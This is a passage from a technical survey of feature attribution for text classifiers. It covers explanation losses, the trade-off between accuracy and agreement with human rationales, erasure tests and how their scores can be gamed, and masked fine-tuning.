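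The opposite case, where the output needs both words, can mislead integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$. The table compares the two functions, with a baseline of zero:

| | Either word is enough: $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at (1, 1) | Both words are needed: $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
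| Fall when only word 1 is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Fall when only word 2 is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Fall when both are removed | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, both methods give word 2 a score of zero even though removing it eliminates the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues note that another method, which averages over the orders in which the words could be added, would give each word 0.5. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

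The left-hand column shows why removing one word at a time isn't a complete test of reliance either, and it also shows a weakness in gradient penalties. Suppose word 1 is "terrible" and word 2 is the shortcut "Tuesday". In a review that contains both, the gradient at "Tuesday" is zero and stays zero under small changes to the weights, so the penalty has no effect. In a review with "Tuesday" but not "terrible", "Tuesday" raises the output from 0 to 1. The penalty could correct this only if the training data included such reviews with "Tuesday" marked as irrelevant.

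### From a small change to a missing word

A word cannot be partly removed from a sentence, so someone who tests a classifier either replaces the word's embedding with another, such as that of the mask token, or deletes the word. Deletion also moves every later word one position earlier, which changes their position embeddings. The gradient at the deleted word does not measure the effect of these other changes.

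Studies of language models have compared gradient estimates with the effects of actual replacements. They replaced the activations of internal components rather than input words, but they also estimated each effect by multiplying the gradient by the change. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the true effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. *AtP* (2024) found that gradients missed many real effects where the softmax inside attention had saturated, as in the tanh example.

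Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the replaced component. The curvature at the component itself was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network ($r=0.04$), and using it as a correction produced errors of more than 750 per cent. A better correction, which divided the replacement into five smaller steps and used second derivatives of the whole network at each, reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. A change to an input word passes through all the layers, so it can produce the same kind of error.

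Enguehard's method deals with the gap directly. It changes one word at a time, following the path from the mask token to the real word while the rest of the text stays fixed. By completeness, the word's score before normalisation is exactly

$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with word }i\text{ masked})$$

On BERT with short film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.345 to 0.392. But the integral is unnecessary if the aim is one score per word. Running the classifier on the text with and without the mask and subtracting the outputs gives the same number, without the 50 gradients per word that Enguehard used.

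### Why accuracy and a low loss are not enough

Accuracy depends on the classifier's outputs for complete texts, and the explanation loss depends on the gradients at those texts. Neither depends on the outputs when a word is missing, so a classifier can keep its accuracy and reach a low explanation loss while still relying on words with small gradients. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) found in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that gradients can point to irrelevant words while the predictions stay almost the same.

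Gradients are often informative when they haven't been trained to match a target. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments with a single planted token, the gradient norm of an ordinary BERT classifier ranked that token first in 99 per cent of cases on all three datasets. This is good evidence for using gradients to examine ordinary classifiers, but not ones trained with an explanation loss, because that training favours any change that brings the gradients closer to the target, including steeper saturation or a shift of the logits. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running a model many times on altered inputs to find out how it responds to changes, instead of inferring this from attributions.

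## What accuracy is lost when the explanation loss is forced low

A classifier may lose no accuracy if it can lower the explanation loss without changing what it relies on. If it has to stop relying on some words, it may lose useful evidence. How much it loses depends partly on how low the explanation loss has to go, which is set in advance in constrained training but not in joint training.

### Why a bound can cost accuracy

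Constrained training looks for the classifier with the lowest classification loss among those that keep the explanation loss within a bound $b$:

$$V(b)=\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

Lowering $b$ rules out some classifiers and adds none, so the best attainable loss $V(b)$ either stays the same or rises. It stays the same only if a classifier that meets the tighter bound does as well as the previous best.

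Suppose 90 per cent of texts contain a decisive word that an annotator would mark. The other 10 per cent contain only an outside cue, such as a director's name, which indicates the right label 80 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses the cue when there is no decisive word has an accuracy of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 98 per cent. A classifier that ignores the cue has to guess on those texts, so its accuracy is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 95 per cent. An explanation loss that stops the classifier from using the cue therefore lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points.

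On texts from another source, the result can go either way:

| Texts | Uses the cue | Ignores the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training texts | 98% | 95% |
| New domain, cue right 20% of the time | 92% | 95% |
| New domain, cue right 80% of the time, decisive words in only 60% of texts | 92% | 80% |

Ignoring the cue helps if it is a shortcut that misleads in the new domain, but does more harm than it did in training if the cue still works and the decisive words are rarer.

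The argument about $V(b)$ applies only to the best attainable value of the training objective. Accuracy on new texts can rise when the explanation loss is bounded, because the bound may reduce overfitting. It can also fall by more than the argument implies, because training may fail to find the best classifier the bound allows.

### A fixed weight or a fixed bound

Joint training doesn't set a bound, and no choice of $\lambda$ is guaranteed to give the same classifier as a given bound. Take three classifiers with invented losses:

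| Classifier | Classification loss | Explanation loss | Sum at λ = 2 | Sum at λ = 3.33 | Sum at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.495 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

A has the lowest sum when $\lambda$ is below 3.33, and C has the lowest above that value. Joint training therefore never selects B, although constrained training with a bound of 0.045 does select it.

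Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that minimising a weighted sum of losses can miss solutions like B where the trade-off curve bulges towards higher losses. This can happen in neural networks because their losses are not convex. They prove it for the problem of minimising $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x\le\epsilon$, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$, but minimising the weighted sum $\cos x+c\sin x$ gives 0 or $\pi/2$ for every $c\ge 0$.

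Even when a suitable penalty coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, where at least half of a network's weights had to be zero, a systematic search for the coefficient took seven complete runs.

The usual way to impose a bound is to let $\lambda$ change during training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}-b)\big)$$

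If the explanation loss is 0.43, the bound is 0.35 and the step size $\eta$ is 1, an update raises $\lambda$ by 0.08. Once the explanation loss drops below the bound, updates lower $\lambda$. Between updates, the program trains the classifier's weights as in joint training, using the current $\lambda$. Ramirez and colleagues caution that a classifier may satisfy a bound on its training data but not on new data.

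### An experiment with sentiment classifiers

Ferreira and colleagues compared joint and constrained training in the February 2025 version of their paper. They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a BERT variant that can process long texts, on 6,920 short film reviews from SST, then tested it on SST and on longer reviews from four other sources. Each average covers 15 training runs with different random seeds.

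For joint training, they tried $\lambda$ values of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and chose 1.0 based on cross-entropy. For constrained training, they first trained classifiers on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go. With input times gradient, the loss reached 0.349 on held-out texts, so they set the bound at 0.35. From each constrained run, they kept the version with the lowest cross-entropy among those whose explanation loss was less than 10 per cent above the bound.

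They measured agreement with the human rationales by the chance that a marked token scores higher than an unmarked one, where 50 per cent is what random scores would give. The results for input times gradient were as follows, with the standard deviation across runs after each F1 score:

| | No explanation loss | Joint training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on SST | 50.7 | 53.8 | 81.5 |
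| F1 on SST | 94.4 ± 0.5 | 94.1 ± 0.6 | 91.6 ± 1.5 |
| F1 on Amazon film and TV reviews | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 84.3 ± 0.9 | 80.0 ± 2.6 |
| F1 on Yelp | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 89.0 ± 6.2 |
| F1 on IMDB | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 83.4 ± 7.6 |
| F1 on Movies | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 91.1 ± 3.4 | 75.8 ± 15.1 |

Joint training did not clearly reduce accuracy, but it raised agreement by only 3 points, from a level no better than chance, and left the explanation loss at 0.432, well above the achievable 0.349. Constrained training lowered the loss to 0.358 and raised agreement by 31 points, but it also reduced F1 on SST by 2.8 points, which is too large a drop to attribute to variation between runs.

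On Movies the average drop was 15.2 points, but the constrained runs varied so much that the average describes few of them. Both losses fell with only about one seed in three, so Ferreira and colleagues had to train extra models to get 15. Some of the measured drop may therefore reflect the difficulty of training with this constraint rather than the best result possible under it.

The fixed target of 1 for every marked token may reduce accuracy further, because Ferreira and colleagues rescale the input-times-gradient scores of each text so that their squares add up to 1. If a text has four marked tokens, their scores can average at most 0.5, and only when all four are equal. A very low explanation loss therefore requires the classifier to depend about equally on every marked token, which is stricter than requiring it to depend on the marked tokens in any proportion.

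### Why the drop was larger on other texts

The drop in F1 grew with the length of the reviews:

| Test set | Average length in tokens | Drop in F1 with constrained training |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 25 | 2.8 |
| Amazon | 107 | 3.9 |
| Yelp | 168 | 5.4 |
| IMDB | 288 | 7.9 |
| Movies | 786 | 15.2 |

The training texts were all short, so the bound limited gradients only on short texts. The classifier's behaviour on long texts may have changed in ways the explanation loss did not measure.

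A smaller test also suggests that text length matters. Ferreira and colleagues marked the important words in 50 short Yelp reviews by correcting a language model's first draft. On these reviews, the constrained classifiers scored 94.5 and ordinary ones 93.7, while agreement rose from 51.5 to 69.8. On Movies, where F1 fell most, agreement rose only from 58.1 to 61.6. Even classifiers trained on the explanation loss alone reached an agreement of only 59.8 there.

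Ferreira and colleagues conclude that accuracy on new domains falls when classifiers rely too much on human-marked words. Their results on Movies are weak evidence for this, because agreement on those reviews hardly improved. Agreement did improve on the short Yelp reviews, and accuracy did not drop there. But with only 50 reviews, one more error lowers accuracy by 2 points, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed.

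### Attention guidance costs less and changes less

Ferreira and colleagues trained two attention-based attributions, last-layer attention and attention rollout. Rollout combines the attention of all the layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the final vector. They used other methods, including ALTI and DecompX, only for analysis. These two trace each token's contribution using the network's vectors as well as its attention weights.

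The table gives agreement with human rationales on SST for each attribution method, followed by F1. Each column after the first shows results for a different guided attribution under constrained training.

| | No explanation loss | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 | 42.9 |
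| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 81.5 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 56.8 | 81.3 | 64.8 |
| F1 on SST | 94.4 | 94.5 | 91.1 | 91.6 |
| F1 on Movies | 91.0 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 75.8 |

Guiding the last layer's attention made it match the human rationales with almost no loss of accuracy. But the non-guided attributions hardly changed, apart from a moderate rise for ALTI. The classifier can attend to the position of "gorgeous" in the last layer and still use what "movie" contributed to that position in earlier layers. Joint training with this attribution similarly raised the agreement of the last layer's attention from 36 to 79 but left the layers below almost unchanged.

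Guiding input times gradient raised agreement for every non-guided method, although the rise for DecompX was only 7 points. This suggests that the constraint changed the computation and not just the gradients. Guiding attention rollout usually changed the non-guided attributions more, while accuracy fell by a similar amount on SST and by only 1.4 points on Movies. The collapse in accuracy on Movies is therefore not a general result of making a classifier rely on marked words.

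Ferreira and colleagues compared the constrained classifiers' attributions with those of ordinary classifiers to see whether the constraint had changed them, regardless of their agreement with people. On SST, the ALTI attributions of two ordinary classifiers had a rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation between an ordinary classifier and a constrained one was 0.63 when the constraint used last-layer attention, 0.34 when it used input times gradient and 0.23 when it used rollout.

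Joint training with last-layer attention also raised average F1 on Movies from 91.0 to 93.1. Much of this gain came from fewer poor runs, and the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 2.4. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains need human rationales. They trained BERT and DeBERTa, a similar network, to classify sentiment, hate speech and political stance. For comparison, they guided attention towards the same number of randomly selected tokens, avoiding human-marked ones where possible.

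Guiding attention to random tokens often improved accuracy about as much as guiding it to human rationales, although human rationales worked better against shortcuts Herrewijnen and colleagues had planted. To find out why random tokens helped, they trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. Ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps, but the attention-guided classifiers did not. The researchers suggest that attention guidance mostly acts as noise that hinders overfitting.

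They also explained their classifiers with SHAP, which scores words by how the output changes when different combinations of words are missing. Classifiers whose attention agreed more with the human rationales did not have SHAP scores that agreed more with them. This supports the finding that attention guidance does little to change what a classifier relies on, and extends it to other models and tasks.

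### Raising λ

Constrained training shows how much accuracy is lost when the explanation loss is held below one very low bound. To see how accuracy changes as the explanation loss falls toward that bound, Ferreira and colleagues repeated joint training with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 1, 5, 10 and 100, using five runs for each value.

With large enough values of $\lambda$, the explanation loss reached about the same minimum as when it was the only training objective, but cross-entropy rose as the explanation loss fell. For last-layer attention, even small values of $\lambda$ lowered the explanation loss, and cross-entropy rose modestly. Attention rollout needed larger values, and cross-entropy rose more steeply. Input times gradient showed a similar trade-off. Joint training at $\lambda=1$ therefore seemed not to harm classification because the weight was too small to have much effect.

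The sweep measures cross-entropy on held-out SST texts, which can rise without accuracy falling. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the cross-entropy on that text rises from 0.05 to 0.22, but the prediction is still right. The sweep therefore doesn't show how much F1 a classifier loses at levels of agreement between the 53.8 of joint training and the 81.5 of constrained training. A moderate improvement in agreement might lower F1 by much less than 2.8 points.

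### What the cost is a cost of

Ferreira and colleagues tested only one pretrained model on one task, sentiment analysis. They think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently. Few datasets have human rationales for texts from several sources, so the experiment is hard to repeat elsewhere.

This experiment, too, targeted plausibility, so it measured the accuracy lost by making a classifier rely on human-marked words. In the example with the director's name, a faithful attribution could mark the name and the classifier could keep its 98 per cent accuracy. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much accuracy would be lost by making gradients describe a classifier faithfully without changing which words it relies on.

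Human rationales are also uncertain targets, because annotators disagree about which words matter. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.49 for HateXplain, a set of English social media posts labelled normal, offensive or hateful, and 0.62 for a set of Portuguese comments about politicians. A model with a very low explanation loss on such data closely matches one version of the rationale, even where another annotator would have chosen different words.

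How the annotators' marks are combined may also affect accuracy. When Muscato and colleagues guided BERT's attention on HateXplain with the words that most annotators had marked, accuracy was 69.6 per cent. It was 67.4 per cent when they used every word that any annotator had marked. They used a single random seed, so the difference could be noise.

### Pareto fronts

When two goals conflict, no single classifier is best at both. A classifier is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of results from all Pareto-optimal classifiers. On SST, the ordinary classifier had the highest F1 and the constrained one had the highest agreement with rationales, so each was better than the other on one goal.

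Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, traced such fronts for text. Their method trains no gradients or other attributions. Instead, it feeds the classifier only the marked words $r$ of a text and compares the logit of the correct class, $z_c$, with the logits for random selections of words from the same text:

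$$-\log\frac{e^{z_c(r)}}{e^{z_c(r)}+\sum_j e^{z_c(r_j)}}$$

Suppose the marked words "gorgeous" and "witty" give a logit of 3.0 for "positive", and two random selections of words, $r_1$ and $r_2$, give 1.0 and 0.5. The loss is then 0.20. It falls if the marked words raise the logit further or the random words raise it less.

This contrastive loss measures the classifier's output on actual selections of words, so the classifier can't lower it by changing only its gradients. But the loss depends on the logit of a single class, so shifting all the logits equally can lower it without changing any prediction. Resck and colleagues also penalise large weights, which limits such shifts but doesn't rule them out.

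Only the final classification layer was trained, with the rest of the network fixed. This makes both losses convex, so minimizing a weighted sum of them can reach every Pareto-optimal solution, unlike in the example with classifiers A, B and C. For the main experiment, an algorithm selected weights to cover the Pareto front, which produced 30 classifiers.

Resck and colleagues then picked one classifier for each model and dataset. The table compares each with ordinary training, in percentage points. The first number is the change in accuracy, and the second is the change in how well LIME ranks the marked words above the others.

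| Data | DistilBERT | BERT-Mini | Word frequencies with logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, without the offensive posts | −0.80, +1.11 | −0.84, +2.46 | −9.35, +6.96 |
| Film reviews | −0.28, +0.50 | +0.28, +0.39 | +0.56, +0.85 |
| Sentiment of tweets | +0.09, +1.32 | +0.37, +0.64 | +0.24, +0.40 |

The two neural networks' accuracy changed by less than 1 point, but their gains in agreement were also small. The one large gain in agreement, 7 points, came with a drop of over 9 points in accuracy. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Resck and colleagues chose the classifiers by looking at plots of the test results. Their training procedure gives the same result every time, so variation across seeds can't be used to judge which differences matter.

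They also compared their method with attention guidance on the full HateXplain data. Attention guidance had higher accuracy (67.5 per cent against 66.5), but their method had better agreement (73.0 against 72.0). Which is better depends on how much a user values accuracy relative to agreement.

Out-of-domain accuracy can rise while in-domain accuracy falls. Resck and colleagues trained DistilBERT classifiers on HateXplain and also tested them on HatEval, a set of tweets focused on hate speech against particular groups. The selected classifier lost 0.8 points on HateXplain but gained 0.47 on HatEval. Another classifier on the front lost 3.64 points and gained 1.32. The gains are small, but they match the example of a cue that misleads in a new domain.

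### How to report the trade-off

A single result can understate or overstate the accuracy loss. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa on HateXplain with input times gradient as the guided attribution. Accuracy was 0.78 and F1 was 0.82, the same as without the explanation loss. They tried nine values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10 and chose the one with the best F1 on held-out data, which favours values that leave the classifier's predictions unchanged.

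The main results of Qureshi and colleagues report how well attributions agreed with the human rationales only for the classifiers trained with an explanation loss. Without the same measurement for the ordinary classifier, these results don't show whether the explanation loss improved agreement. The unchanged accuracy could mean that agreement can be improved without losing accuracy, or that agreement improved little.

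A useful report would cover the whole curve, from training without the explanation loss to the lowest explanation loss that training can reach. For ordinary training and for each $\lambda$ or bound, it would give the explanation loss, the agreement between guided and non-guided attributions, and the accuracy. Any recommended setting would be selected on held-out data rather than test data. Stating a bound makes the result easier to check, because anyone can measure whether the classifier meets it. Ramirez and colleagues point out that relaxing a requirement by lowering a penalty weight can be mistaken for ordinary tuning.

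The number of runs matters most where results are unstable. The 15.2-point drop on Movies is about 3.7 times its standard error with 15 runs, but with three runs and the same spread it would be only 1.7 times, so a drop that large could easily look like noise. Researchers should also report how many runs failed, since leaving out two thirds of them hides much of the practical difficulty of constrained gradient training.

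Finally, the curve has to cover both in-domain and out-of-domain texts. Across their training runs, Ferreira and colleagues found that neither F1 on SST nor agreement with human rationales predicted F1 on the other datasets. A developer who has only in-domain data therefore can't reliably pick the runs that will do well out of domain, and the average and spread across runs are a better guide than the best run.

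## Erasure tests and what training does to them

Agreement with human rationales does not show that a classifier relies on the marked words, so researchers who want to claim faithfulness usually report comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They can compute both for any classifier and attribution method without knowing the correct explanation. But these scores measure faithfulness only if a classifier's output on a text with missing words shows what those words contributed to its output on the full text. This is doubtful even for ordinary classifiers, and training can make it false.

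### Unfamiliar texts

Deleting words can lower a classifier's confidence just because the remaining text is unlike its training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) made this objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They point out that, for a given trained model, removing the words clearly caused the output to change. But the output on unfamiliar text depends on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

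Their example is a BERT classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, an input that never occurred in training, so every word is compared with the classifier's output for that input. Suppose two training runs both give "gorgeous" a probability of 0.95, but one gives the mask token 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20. Comprehensiveness is then 0.05 for the first classifier and 0.75 for the second, although both learned the same thing about "gorgeous".

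The score also depends on how the evaluator removes words. Hase and colleagues removed random words from film reviews and sentence pairs in five ways, using ten training runs each of BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or blocked attention to them. Replacing the words' embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token.

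Missing words can also push predictions towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure this missingness bias by comparing the share of inputs that a model assigns to each class, $q_c$, with the share $q'_c$ after they remove random parts of the inputs:

$$\sum_c q'_c\log\frac{q'_c}{q_c}$$

If a classifier calls 50 per cent of complete reviews positive, but only 20 per cent of reviews with missing words, the bias is 0.19. Deleting any words would then tend to raise comprehensiveness for positive reviews and lower it for negative ones, regardless of how good the explanation is.

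A bias above zero isn't always a fault. If a classifier labels 60 per cent of reviews positive and then receives reviews with every word masked, its best guess is "positive" each time. The formula gives this sensible behaviour a bias of 0.51.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the model. They transform its logits $z$ into $Wz+b$, where the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are learned so that an input with missing parts gets the same class as the complete input. On chest X-rays this lowered the bias from 0.170 to 0.009, and they report reductions on medical exam questions as well. On brain scans, explanations from LIME and SHAP also scored better on sufficiency. That gain is partly a direct result of the method, because the correction is trained to keep the model's answer the same whichever parts are missing.

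### Retraining after removal

Another response is to train a new classifier on texts with the words already removed, so that the shortened test texts resemble its training data. Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deletes the highest-scoring words from every training and test text before training the new model. If this model is less accurate than one trained after random deletions, the highest-scoring words contained useful information.

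Erasure tests that retrain the classifier can fail when words are redundant. Suppose every positive review contains both "gorgeous" and "witty", and the classifier relies only on "gorgeous". A faithful attribution marks "gorgeous", and the test deletes it from every review, but a classifier trained on the edited reviews learns to use "witty" instead. Accuracy stays the same, so the faithful attribution scores no better than a random one.

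A recursive version from 2022 reduces this problem by deleting a few words at a time and recomputing the attributions after each retraining. Once "gorgeous" is deleted, the new attributions highlight "witty", and accuracy falls when that word is deleted too. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* lists three remaining problems: the repeated training takes a lot of computation, the choice of deleted words can leak the correct label, and the test measures a series of new models instead of the model being explained.

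Retraining works especially poorly with explanation losses. Each new classifier would also have to be trained with the explanation loss to resemble the original, but the words that the loss targets are the ones most likely to be missing.

### High scores without better explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised the erasure scores of existing BERT classifiers while leaving their predictions and explanations for complete texts essentially unchanged. This showed that the scores do little to limit a classifier's behaviour. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

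They did this by putting a second BERT model, a case detector, in front of the classifier. They trained it to recognise whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or a text without its highlighted words, and in the last two cases which label the explanation was for. The combined system then works as follows:

- For a complete text, it returns the original classifier's output.
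- For highlighted words alone, it gives the explained label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its highlighted words, it gives that label a probability of 0.

The table shows Hsia and colleagues' results on the Movies reviews when they highlighted the top 10 per cent of tokens. F1 was 92.4 throughout. They reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table restores it, so lower sufficiency is better.

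| Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

With the detector in place, random words had a higher comprehensiveness than any real attribution method had without it. (The paper prints identical figures for random words on another dataset, BoolQ, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

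Sufficiency had little room to improve on Movies, but on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage, both scores moved. For integrated gradients, comprehensiveness rose from 0.03 to 0.73 and sufficiency fell from 0.00 to −0.25. The two scores have a joint limit, because the probability for the full text cancels when one subtracts sufficiency from comprehensiveness:

$$\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus r)\big]-\big[p(x)-p(r)\big]=p(r)-p(x\setminus r)\le 1$$

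On BoolQ this difference rose from 0.04 to 0.98, almost the maximum. On two other datasets F1 fell by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector sometimes misclassified complete texts as altered.

The detector is contrived, but the experiment shows that a classifier can score nearly perfectly for reasons unrelated to how it classifies complete texts. A single network trained to raise these scores could learn to do the same.

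Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a test in which a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, predicts the label from the highlighted words alone. They highlighted the ten words in each review most typical of the label the classifier had predicted, using no other information about the classifier. The evaluator then reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, close enough to the classifier's 92.5 per cent to pass.

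### Training on the scores themselves

Some methods make comprehensiveness and sufficiency part of the training loss. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, replaced the probabilities in the two scores with cross-entropies for the correct label. Writing $\ell$ for the cross-entropy, their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}=\max\big(-m_c,\ \ell(x)-\ell(x\setminus r)\big)+m_c$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}=\max\big(-m_s,\ \ell(r)-\ell(x)\big)+m_s$$

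The margins $m_c$ and $m_s$ stop training from pushing the differences ever further.

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for a full review, 0.40 without the highlighted words and 0.90 for those words alone. The cross-entropies are 0.05, 0.92 and 0.11. With $m_c=1$, the comprehensiveness loss is 0.13, and it reaches zero once the probability without the highlighted words drops to 0.35. With $m_s=0.1$, the sufficiency loss is 0.15.

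Picking the top-scoring words is not a differentiable step, so in the basic version of UNIREX these losses adjust the classifier to fit the chosen words but don't train the part that chooses them. One variant shares most of its network between classifying and choosing words, so the losses affect both.

Chan and colleagues tested what happens when the chosen words are good, bad or arbitrary. The figures below are for short film reviews, averaged over three training runs:

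| Words highlighted during training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1 |
| Marked by people | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8 |
| Not marked by people | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5 |
| Top integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0 |

Comprehensiveness was about the same for words people had marked as for words they had left unmarked. Accuracy also hardly depended on which set was used. The comparison lacks scores for the same words on an ordinary classifier, so it doesn't show how much the training raised those scores. Integrated gradients did best on both scores, although Chan and colleagues used only three steps along the path because 50 would have taken too long.

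UNIREX's main result is an average gain of 32.9 per cent over the strongest earlier methods on five datasets. The gain is measured on a composite that rescales each score so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then averages faithfulness, agreement with people and task performance. The faithfulness part consists of the two scores that UNIREX trains on, and the researchers also used the composite to choose the loss weights.

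Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, extended the training to the part that chooses the words. Their program estimates a gradient for this step by comparing the words it selects now with those it would select after a small adjustment to the scores. They trained on e-SNLI sentence pairs and also tested on MNLI, a more varied set, and HANS, whose pairs mislead classifiers that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. Each cell gives the result without and then with the explanation losses:

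| Test data | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.5 → 90.3 | 0.243 → 0.329 | 0.205 → 0.059 |
| MNLI | 74.7 → 74.1 | 0.212 → 0.310 | 0.206 → 0.109 |
| HANS | 67.1 → 66.1 | 0.272 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.071 |

The scores also improved on unfamiliar data, so the classifier had not just memorised how to treat its training texts. But accuracy on HANS did not rise. The classifier apparently relied on the shortcuts about as often as before, even though its explanations scored much better.

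The explanations were also less sufficient when the classifier was wrong, at 0.157 compared with 0.049 for correct predictions. This may be because REFER and UNIREX compute their losses for the correct label instead of the predicted one. A user who wants to know why the classifier made a mistake would therefore get a weaker explanation.

After such training, a high comprehensiveness score still shows that the classifier loses confidence when the highlighted words are missing. But it is much weaker evidence that the classifier relies on those words in complete texts, because the classifier may have learned to recognise altered texts instead. Testing on new reviews doesn't distinguish between these possibilities if the evaluator alters the reviews in the same way as in training.

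Some methods search for the best explanation of a fixed classifier. Hase and colleagues, for example, searched for the words whose removal changed the output most. Such a search can find odd combinations of words, but unlike training, it can't change how the classifier responds to them.

### Training on randomly masked texts

The best reply to these objections is to routinely include texts with missing words in training. Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for faithfulness. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of a change to the input within a stated tolerance, and validity means that the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Gradients can fail on agreement, and ordinary erasure tests fail on validity because the model's training did not cover texts with missing words.

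Agreement is a stricter requirement than a high comprehensiveness score. Two attributions that rank the words alike get the same comprehensiveness score, even if one predicts that removing "gorgeous" lowers the output by 0.1 and the other predicts a drop of 3. At most one of those predictions can be within a tight tolerance of the actual change.

Validity, however, is too weak on its own. The case detector built by Hsia and colleagues also learned from texts with missing words, as did the classifiers in UNIREX and REFER. The important difference is which answer training rewards for such texts. When "gorgeous" is deleted from a positive review that still contains "witty", the comprehensiveness loss rewards the classifier for lowering its confidence that the review is positive, whereas training on random masks with the correct label rewards it for using "witty".

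*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* takes the second approach, which it calls masked fine-tuning. The method leaves half the texts in each batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, it draws a random masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and masks that share of the tokens at random. The target is always the correct label.

Masked fine-tuning did not lower RoBERTa's average accuracy on any of 16 datasets, though it took up to about twice as many passes through the data. With the larger version of RoBERTa, some runs failed on two sets of artificial reasoning tasks. On fully masked texts, ordinary classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class, while those trained with masking did about as well. The researchers also tested whether the network's internal activations on masked test texts differed from those on held-out data. They clearly did for ordinary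 classifiers, but after masked fine-tuning the test rarely detected a difference, which doesn't prove that there is none.

They then masked the highest-scoring tokens a few at a time, recomputed the attributions after each step and recorded the classifier's performance. As a baseline, they masked random tokens on the same classifier. The score is the area between the two performance curves, as a percentage of what masking everything at once would achieve:

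| Attribution method | Short film reviews | Artificial reasoning task (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 40 | 96 |
| Input times gradient | −12 | 66 |
| Integrated gradients | 106 | 136 |
| Masking one token at a time | 171 | 136 |
| Search for the best masking order | 187 | 139 |

Scores can exceed 100 because a method that identifies which words support the label can mask only those and push the classifier to the opposite answer. Input times gradient, a common choice for explanation losses, did worse than random tokens on the film reviews. These classifiers were trained without an explanation loss, so the result measures the method's ordinary accuracy and doesn't show how training with one could change it.

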